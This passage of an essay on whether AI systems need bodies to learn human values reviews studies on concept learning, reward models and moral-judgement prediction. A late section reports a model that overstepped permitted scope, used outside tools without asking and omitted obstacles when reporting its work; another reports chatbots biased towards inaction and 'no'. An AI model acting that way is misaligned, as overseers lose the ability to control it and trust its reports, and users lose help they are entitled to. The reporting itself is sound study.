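When people think of "art", they may mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. To see whether the models at least mentioned feelings for the same words as people did, the researchers measured how closely the models' mix of answers matched people's from word to word. The best model reached a correlation of 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the best model reached 0.33 and the human figure was 0.91. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably better.

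The researchers then asked the same models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, including emotion, morality, touch and movement. The best model now reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. So the models had much of the relevant information, but when they were free to choose what to mention, they did not use it as people do.

Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of this inside Google's Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Some parts tracked the bodily and social content of words, and when the researchers strengthened them, the model mentioned more properties of that kind.

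People can also have information without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could correctly name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Similarly, the patients who felt no pain gave normal ratings to injuries described in words but lower ratings to injuries shown in silent videos.

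The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a model lacks the information that low blood sugar makes people shaky, its developers need to supply it, perhaps from medical recordings. If the model has that information but still books Nora's hardest meeting for the third afternoon of her fast, more recordings may not help. The developers could instead instruct it to account for the person's physical state before it plans anything, or train it on examples where that state matters.

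The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 probably exaggerates the practical problem. The human figure compares the averages of whole groups, and one person's four answers would match the group's much less closely. In the first experiment, people had responded to German words and the models to English translations, but this can't easily explain the similar result in the second experiment. More importantly, listing associations differs from giving advice. A model that answers "justice" with "law" and "court" might still take account of someone's anger when they describe how their landlord treated them.

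### Evidence that text carries more

Some researchers have found a good deal of sensory knowledge in models trained only on text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to predict text and had received no further training from human feedback. They gave their main model, LLaMA3-70B, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. They then used the internal pattern it formed for each concept, rather than its answers to questions, to predict people's judgements.

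The patterns predicted how people rate things on many scales, such as how fast or how large different animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.817. The patterns were worse at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The model matched people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score was about 68%. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. Blind participants also struggled most with colour, so text may convey colour badly.

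Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The models' answers correlated with people's judgements in all six areas, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the answers about colour. They found that training on pictures gave GPT-4 no particular advantage in judging visual things, which is a reason to be cautious about the gains that Xu and Peng's group linked to pictures.

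In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of how 2,358 words relate to the senses and movement. The model's ratings had matched people's very poorly, but on 1,572 other words the training raised the overall match from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch words raised the match for English words to 0.58. It also improved the ratings for movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

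Before this training, the model's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings. It seems more likely that the model used the scale differently from people, and that the extra training partly taught it how to answer, than that it lacked the information that people can see apples, which it can presumably describe. Training it on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less. Wu and colleagues therefore haven't shown that a model trained to give better ratings will also give better advice to someone who is hungry.

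Their result weakens one form of the claim about the data. The new information came from people with bodies, but it reached the model as words and numbers. If people can write down enough of what their bodies have taught them, a model can learn it from text and recorded judgements. This works only if someone thinks of the right questions and gets people to answer them, and if people can report what they feel.

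Machines can predict some emotional reactions without language. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Colin Conwell and colleagues (2025) studied 180 computer-vision models trained on ordinary tasks such as recognising objects. They fitted a simple formula that used each model's internal activity to predict how pleasant, exciting or beautiful people find a picture. The formula accounted for most of the explainable variation in people's average ratings, although none of the models had a heartbeat or anything resembling an emotion. But the researchers needed human ratings to fit the formula, so the predictions depended on people's reports as well as on pictures. The averages also leave out what a picture means to one person. For example, a photograph of a beach that most people like might remind one viewer of a funeral.

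### Do gaps in concepts cause mistakes about values?

A model could be wrong about how flowers smell and still know perfectly well that people like getting them. To see when a gap of this sort would matter, consider a learner that uses what it has already been told to judge something new. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse learners that do this by comparing actions. One of their formulas is:

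predicted value of a new action = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of ratings the person has already given, K contains the similarities between the rated actions, and k* contains the similarity of the new action to each of them. If the rated actions have nothing in common, the prediction is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by how similar its action is to the new one.

Suppose that during her fast Nora has rated "order me a pizza" at −8 and "book me a desk by the window" at 4. Her assistant is now considering an available desk above a bakery. A learner that compares actions mainly by their wording might give this one a similarity of 0.1 to the pizza and 0.9 to the window desk. It would predict a rating of 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 4, or 2.8, and book the desk. A learner that accounted for how the smell of bread affects a hungry person might use similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 and predict −5.2. Both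 learners have the same ratings from Nora, so their predictions differ only because they judge similarity differently.

Wynn and colleagues tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, most of them about right and wrong, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They collected people's judgements of how similar the actions were, and averaged 20 people's ratings of how well each action reflected values such as honesty, fairness and compassion. A simple learner then chose actions and received the ratings as rewards. In each run it used a fixed set of similarities taken from one language model. The researchers trained it on 25 actions and tested it on the other 25.

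Learners whose similarities were closer to people's generally did better. For morality, this closeness correlated at 0.63 with average reward on the new actions, and it also went with fewer harmful choices on them. The learner also did worse when the researchers scrambled the similarities in a simulation, and better when they gradually moved a language model's similarities towards people's. The similarities between old and new actions mattered more than those among the old ones, as the bakery example would suggest.

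In a control experiment, a learner compared actions only by the length of their descriptions. During 1,000 choices, it chose 594 actions that people rated as more immoral than moral, while a learner that used people's judgments of how similar the actions were chose about 38. A learner with badly wrong concepts can therefore do a lot of harm while it is still learning, even if all its feedback is correct.

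The study gives much weaker evidence about modern chat models. When the researchers gave nine of them the ratings in ordinary text and let them choose, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1. Most of these models chose fewer than one immoral action per run on average, so there was little room for better concepts to improve the result. Their developers had already trained them extensively on what people approve of. (How far that training lets a model judge unfamiliar moral cases is a separate question.)

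The experiment also wasn't designed to test bodily knowledge. A model can know that theft resembles fraud without knowing what it is like to smell bread when hungry, and a list of actions about justice mostly tests the first kind of knowledge. Two of the ten sets of ratings, how enjoyable and how difficult an action is, depend more on the individual. Human-like similarities helped less for enjoyment (a correlation of 0.23) than for morality, and they gave no reliable benefit for difficulty on new actions.

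Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on a person's own abilities. That is plausible, and it would mean that even a perfect copy of the average person's concepts has limits. An assistant relying on one would still send Nora up the canteen stairs when her ankle was broken.

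## Can a system learn what people value from text and recorded choices?

The assistant learned little from Nora's five missed lunches and a great deal from one typed sentence about her fast. People have written a huge number of similar sentences. They complain of hunger, explain why they can't afford a taxi, describe what a new medicine did to their appetite, and ask strangers whether they were wrong to skip a wedding. The case for learning values from text is that people have already written down much of what their behaviour doesn't show, including their bodily needs, circumstances, beliefs and reasons.

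Text can also convey things that are hard to demonstrate. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, point out that people struggle to show by example that they value *not* doing something. For example, an observer would learn little from watching Nora not read her colleagues' diaries. The researchers used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns and trained language models on half of the 1,387 sentences. One of these models, BERT, correctly sorted 61% of the other sentences into good and bad behaviour before this training, and 91% after it. Twenty people scored 82%, but the comparison is unfair to them because the researchers had asked them whether the behaviour was surprising, while BERT had learned from the comic's own labels.

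### How comparisons become a score

The reward models that developers train on people's comparisons are neural networks. Each one reads a conversation and a possible answer and gives the answer a score r. The scores predict which of two answers a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model again, for two options. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the scores with a strength proportional to 1 minus the probability the network had assigned to the person's choice, so a choice given a 5% probability pushes 19 times as hard as one given 95%.

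The network takes the whole conversation as input, so its scores can depend on what people have written about themselves. If Nora has written that she is fasting, the network can give a lower score to an answer that recommends a bakery. A learner with no variable for hunger would otherwise get this wrong, but her message supplies the missing information.

Disagreement between people is harder to represent. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater slightly preferred the blunt answer and sometimes chose the other by mistake. If the developers then train a chatbot only to score highly, it will give the blunt answer every time, and the 30% will never get what they wanted. (Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the original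 model, which softens this effect.)

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On situations left out of the training data, its labels matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

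This doesn't mean that GPT-4 had learned much less about morality, because Delphi had trained on judgements from the same collection, while GPT-4 was given no examples of the task. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on ordinary text and common-sense questions.

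Delphi also handled changes of context fairly well. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations of this kind. When an added detail changed people's judgements, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as theirs. It also matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

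The researchers then checked Delphi for prejudice with about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with about 6% of those on wealth or social class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi took such statements as descriptions of how poor people are treated, which is often badly.

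Delphi also judged that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where people consider it unclean. A robot with hands would make the same mistake until somebody explained the custom.

Even a perfect predictor of people's judgements would reproduce their prejudices. Jiang and colleagues say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements they collected. They trace their method to a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements, and note that he later wanted to correct those patterns with principles of justice. But *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to an earlier version of the project, argues that a system which issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. That seems right once an assistant acts on the predictions. If Nora's assistant refuses to help her because Delphi predicts that American raters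 would disapprove, it imposes their opinion on her, whatever Delphi's designers intended.

### How close is a correlation of 0.95?

General-purpose chatbots did well at predicting moral judgements without Delphi's special training. For *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sixteen examples and had it rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. The researchers also ran checks to make sure it hadn't simply memorised the scenarios. It still missed some conflicts of loyalty. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

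A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. If people rate three actions at −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though two of the three ratings are off by 2 points. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a more recent comparison with a similar result. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the predictions of GPT-4o and a version of GPT-3.5 with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was high again, but the predictions clearly differed from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

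These gaps matter when an assistant has to weigh one bad thing against another. Suppose Nora can keep her promise to help Ben move house only by telling her manager a small lie. If she would rate the lie at −1 and the broken promise at −3, she should tell the lie. A model that rates both at −4 gives her assistant no reason to prefer either. But if a model's ratings are exaggerated in a regular way, developers can correct the scale with some human ratings, without giving the model a body.

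In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only measure with no significant difference.

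The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. Readers may also have been responding to the writing style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about a similar study that compared ChatGPT's answers with those of university students. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, another comparison with Appiah, the researchers first showed GPT-4 an example of his writing to reduce the effect of style.

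For value learning, though, the bigger problem is that the judges didn't know the people who had written to the column. A better test would be to ask those people later whether the advice had served what they cared about.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. Many researchers had expected this to be very hard to achieve. Soares's cancer-curing machine was dangerous because no programmer could list everything it must leave alone. But programmers don't need a complete list if a language model can judge whether people would accept a plan. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it would be acceptable to kidnap people for medical experiments, without anyone having to write a rule about kidnapping.

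If Barnett is right, this is a serious problem for the claim that a learner needs a body, since GPT-4 had none. His argument is about what a system knows, not whether it would act on that knowledge. It is also about ordinary judgement, and the studies by Dillion's group support it there, at least for average opinion on familiar cases. But a very capable machine would come up with plans that nobody has written about, so it would also have to judge unfamiliar cases well.

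### Changing a single letter

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by taking 30 of the scenarios that Dillion's group had used and changing a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models. Here are some of the results:

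| Original → reworded version | People's average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave someone his coat when it was cold → when it was warm | 3.09 → 1.41 | 3.04 → 3.50 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

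GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.53 on the reworded ones. On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and the model's by 0.42.

The model did just as badly on the beard and the prisoners as on the first two rows, which are about bodily needs for warmth and food. This suggests that its errors don't come from never having been cold or hungry. Many texts imply that a coat is less useful in warm weather, so the model presumably had that information, but it seems not to have used it here. Schröder and colleagues think that language models respond more to how similar two pieces of text look than to how similar their meanings are. If so, the remedy is to train on pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, or to use a model that is better at detecting such differences.

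People don't always read carefully either. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", presumably because some took it to mean helping him across. All four models are also old now, and GPT-4o-mini was small even when new, so current systems might do much better.

One of the other three models was Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues released in 2025. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 on text recording about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, and claimed that the result could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. Centaur therefore seems well suited to testing whether recorded choices are enough. Its ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama 3.1 without the extra training reached 0.64 on the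 reworded scenarios, so the training made no visible difference there. The test covered only moral ratings, so it is stronger evidence against the claim that Centaur works for any such experiment than against its usefulness for experiments like those it was trained on.

Models can also give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A developer can reduce this problem by asking the same question with several labels and orders and combining the answers.

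### Biases stronger than people's own

Some models share people's moral leanings but take them further. In the Moral Machine experiment, people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' choices with people's by measuring how much each characteristic changes the chance that someone is spared. Obeying the law had an effect of 0.4 among human participants and 0.8 in most of the GPT-4o family. Being human rather than a pet had an effect of 0.6 among people and 0.9 in the models. But the models gave age less weight than people did, at 0.2 compared with 0.5, so developers could not make the models match people by shrinking every effect.

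Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a bias towards inaction in language models' moral advice, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first of four experiments, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. The models were more altruistic than people on the collective action problems, but in the dilemmas they favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a later experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both to a user who asks whether she should report a colleague and to one who asks whether she should keep quiet.

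Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The way the reward model calculates scores may be one cause. If raters slightly prefer cautious answers, a chatbot that learns to score highly may give a cautious answer nearly every time. The remedy would then be to change the comparisons or the training, and giving the system a body would change neither.

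Deciding which biases to remove is a further difficulty. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce social prejudice by balancing the data, but that biases in how people reason are harder to correct because they occur throughout language. Some of these biases also help people make decisions, so someone has to choose which ones a model should keep, and that choice can't be settled by adding more data.

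### The people an average leaves out

An assistant could predict average opinion perfectly and still be wrong about Nora. In Schröder and colleagues' survey, people disagreed widely about the execution of surrendering enemy soldiers, giving it an average rating of −2.49 with a standard deviation of 2.37. GPT-4o-mini rated it −4 in all ten attempts. Dillion and colleagues say that a language model can act only as a single participant.

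GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at more than 0.93 with those of men, women and different age groups. But if the groups largely agree about these scenarios, any model that predicts the overall average will match them all. A more useful test is whether GPT-3.5 can predict where two groups differ.

Dillion and colleagues also point out that language models can't represent people whose cultures are missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Most models also poorly reflect the views of Americans who are over 65 or very religious. GPT models lean towards the opinions of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people. So Nora's assistant may start with a poor idea of what a religious fast means to her.

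This partly supports the claim about the data, because the text does lack information about some people's values. But the missing information is mostly about customs, beliefs and priorities, which people could explain if asked in their own language. A camera in a Hadza camp might help a researcher decide what to ask, but an AI system would not learn what the Hadza think just by having a body.

The obvious remedy for an individual is to give the model more information about that person. Schröder and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who used language models to stand in for the users of systems that recommend films and other products. The recommendations became accurate only when the prompt contained a lot of information about the user. A short label like "religious woman, 34" isn't enough, because the model mostly responds with the average for a group. The assistant needs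 information about what Nora has said, what she did afterwards and what was going on at the time.

### Learning how much someone cares about each value

A learner can also try to describe one person's priorities explicitly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the task in two. The learner first works out what each value means in a particular setting, for example that a sustainable route is one that uses little fuel. It does this from comparisons of how well different routes serve the value. It then infers how much weight a particular driver gives each value from the routes the driver takes. With three values, the driver's reward is:

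r = w₁ × sustainability + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × efficiency

The researchers tested this on simulated drivers in a map based on Shanghai's roads. The learner reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave a weight of 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The learner estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. On these roads, fast routes also tended to save fuel, so a driver who cared only about time and comfort looked like one who cared about fuel too.

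This is the canteen problem again, and it would show up when the roads changed. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time but uses four extra units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. The road is worth 0.67 to the driver, so the driver will take it. With the learned weights, it is worth 0.45 − 4 × 0.15, or −0.15, so the learner will predict that the driver avoids it. Watching the driver on roads where speed and fuel use don't go together, or asking the driver directly, would reveal the mistake.

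In the other test, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity. These two values conflicted more clearly, and the learner recovered the weights almost exactly. Each situation's description included how badly injured the firefighter was and whether the equipment was ready. The software had no body, but it could take the firefighter's injuries into account because they were among its inputs.

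Both tests used simulated agents and gave the learner the agents' complete rules for choosing, which nobody has for a human being. The agents also considered their personal needs only to break ties. A real driver who is late to collect his daughter from nursery will take the fastest road whatever he thinks about fuel, so his route would mislead the learner about his values.

The first step also assumes that everyone in a society understands a value in roughly the same way. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give an example where this fails. One person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, and another opposes it because it poisons the community. Both appeal to the same value, so a learner that knew only how much weight each person gave that value could not predict which side either would take.

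### Working out one value from another

Most of what people value never shows in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to show it. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin feels the same way, although they have never met. He infers this by assuming that the cousin cares about his own health, which a scorpion would threaten.

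He proposes that AI systems should infer values from other values in the same way. The value of an outcome o is whatever the person finds good or bad about it in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

For a single consequence x that either happens or doesn't, his formula for the impact comes to:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|not o)]

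The probabilities are the ones the person believes. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Nora and not having it is worth 0. She thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%, so its impact is −10 × (0.04 − 0.10), or 0.6. If she dislikes needles enough to make the injection itself worth −0.2, then being vaccinated is worth 0.4 to her. A learner could not use the 0.4 alone to predict how she values anything else. If it also recorded her reasons, it could predict that an air filter would be worth 0.3 to her if she thought it would cut her risk to 7%, even if she had never considered getting one. It could also predict that she would lose interest in vaccination if she learned she was already immune.

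De Font-Reaulx argues that this matters most for disasters that have never happened. Statistics about past choices predict well which unfamiliar bands a Spotify user will like, but there are no past choices about unprecedented disasters. People can still be sure that others would want to avoid such disasters, because these would destroy things that everyone is known to care about.

His paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. The method also needs a reliable starting point, which can itself be ambiguous because different combinations of basic values and beliefs can lead to the same preferences. If the assistant knows that Nora dislikes hunger but not that she is religious, it will conclude from the formula that she wants a sandwich. He raises another difficulty himself, asking whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if they do so only because they believe it is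 harmless.

The scorpion example supports the claim about the model of the person. The inference works because de Font-Reaulx knows that the cousin has a body that venom can harm. A system could learn that from a first-aid manual without having such a body itself.

### What people say and what they do

People's writing is better evidence of what they say they value than of how they behave. Dillion and colleagues consider language models ill-suited to studying behaviour such as littering, gestures or intimacy in relationships. They do mention that a language model reproduced the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. But people have written about that experiment for decades, so the model may have repeated text it was trained on.

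An assistant that learned only from Nora's messages would expect her to leave work at six. If it learned only from her door pass, it would expect her to leave at eight, which would be a better prediction but might not be what she wants. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but temporarily withholds information from a client because her manager told her to. Her behaviour alone would suggest that she doesn't care much about honesty. Records of behaviour can correct an assistant's predictions, but to work out what someone values it also needs to know about the pressures they are under, such as deadlines, habits and managers, and having a body would not tell it about Nora's manager.

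Nora's body could still matter when her words and behaviour agree. When the pills dull her appetite, she eats little and writes to a friend that she has gone off food. An assistant with both kinds of evidence would confidently conclude that food no longer matters much to her, and would be wrong about what she will want when she stops taking the pills. A sensor might reveal that something had changed. The pills' leaflet might too, if the assistant had read its list of side effects and knew that Nora was taking the pills.

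## Does knowing human values make a system act on them, and would a body help?

An assistant could have all the judgement that Matthew Barnett saw in GPT-4 and still order Nora a pizza during her fast.

### Knowing without caring

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, replied to Barnett in 2023 that they had always expected such an AI to understand what people want. They thought the hard part was getting it to want the same thing. Bensinger had titled a 2013 post on the subject *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A genie may know exactly what you meant by your wish, but that knowledge, like knowledge of the distance to the Moon, affects what it does only if it has a goal that makes use of it.

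Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Nora would rate a pizza at −8 during her fast, but gets a reward of 1 for every order. Improving its predictions wouldn't change that reward. It could even make things worse, since an assistant that can predict when she is hungriest can also predict when she is most likely to give in.

Developers choose the reward too, so they can use a model's judgement of what people would accept to train its behaviour, much as they already use reward models. GPT-4, which had no body, would usually call a kidnapping unacceptable and refuse to help plan it.

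This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Bensinger, because a system can behave well in training for different reasons. One assistant might avoid ordering food because Nora is fasting, and another because its developers penalise complaints. They would act differently only when an order wouldn't lead to a complaint. So the best evidence about motivation comes from cases where a system knows what people want and would score better by ignoring it.

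### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

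Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness". If Nora asks for a meeting room and every room is taken, a lazy assistant gives up, while one that oversteps its authority cancels someone else's booking.

Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor its predecessor has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why Astra stayed within its limits less reliably. The cause presumably lies in how OpenAI built and trained the two models, though Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company had not yet identified it. The case shows that a model can become more capable and less well behaved at the same time. It doesn't show that Astra knew it was overstepping, since it may have misjudged what the user had authorised.

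The UK's AI Security Institute found clearer signs that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, could recognize a limit without respecting it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway. It reasoned, for example, that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Keeping to the rules of a test is also much narrower than respecting what a person values.

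OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it scrapped 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. So OpenAI built a model without a body that it was willing to release, but it hadn't solved the problem of honesty. Nobody has tested a version of Astra with bodily needs, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have helped.

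### People who know what to do and don't do it

Some people with brain damage seem to know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues described an accountant they called EVR. When he was 35, surgery to remove a tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, above the eyes. His IQ was still well above average, but he went bankrupt after a reckless business venture, divorced twice, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested his social and moral reasoning, for example by asking him how to handle awkward situations. He did as well as healthy people or better.

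Damasio explains this with "somatic markers", bodily reactions such as a faster heartbeat or sweating that we come to associate with good or bad outcomes. They make an option feel attractive or alarming before we have thought it through. On this view, EVR could list his options and their consequences, but no option felt better than the others.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) tested the idea with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks carried such large fines that ten cards from them lost $250 on average, while ten cards from the $50 decks gained $250. The ten healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the losing decks and started avoiding them before they could explain why. Three of the six patients with prefrontal damage eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly.

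Other researchers have disputed this interpretation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that they knew which decks were good much earlier than Bechara's group had thought, so they may not have needed a bodily hint. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with this kind of damage then played normally, so their difficulty with the original order may have been abandoning a first impression.

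The role of the body is also in doubt. People with spinal injuries, whose brains get much less information from their bodies, have done about as well at the game as other people, and so have people whose automatic bodily reactions have largely failed. Damasio can reply that the brain sometimes simulates a bodily reaction instead of waiting for one, which he calls an "as-if" loop. But if simulated reactions are enough for people, they might also be enough for a machine that runs them in software.

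Damage in infancy seems to impair moral reasoning as well as behaviour. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other at three months. Both had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

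Perhaps a child who isn't upset by other people's disapproval never learns much from it. If so, caring helps people acquire moral knowledge, and EVR kept his because he had learned it before his operation. Two patients are a very small sample, though, and early damage can disrupt the brain's development in many ways. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later tested eight people whose brains were damaged in childhood or adolescence, and found them unusually willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit. Even if children need feelings to learn right from wrong, language models have learned to predict people's moral judgements in another way.

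It is unclear whether psychopathy is another example of knowing without caring. Psychologists usually diagnose it with a checklist that covers callousness, lack of remorse and a history of antisocial behaviour. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopathic inmates with ten others. Most people, including young children, think that hitting someone would be wrong even without a rule against it, but that talking in class is wrong only if there is a rule. The psychopathic inmates treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules said, possibly to make a good impression.

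Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders that people considered half of the acts on a list morally wrong, and asking which ones. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, although higher scores on some components, including emotional coldness, were associated with poorer answers. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) found similar judgements in 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people without a criminal record, and titled their paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. But a study with only 14 psychopathic offenders could easily miss a modest difference. A later meta-analysis covering more than 4,000 people found that psychopathy is weakly related to moral judgement.

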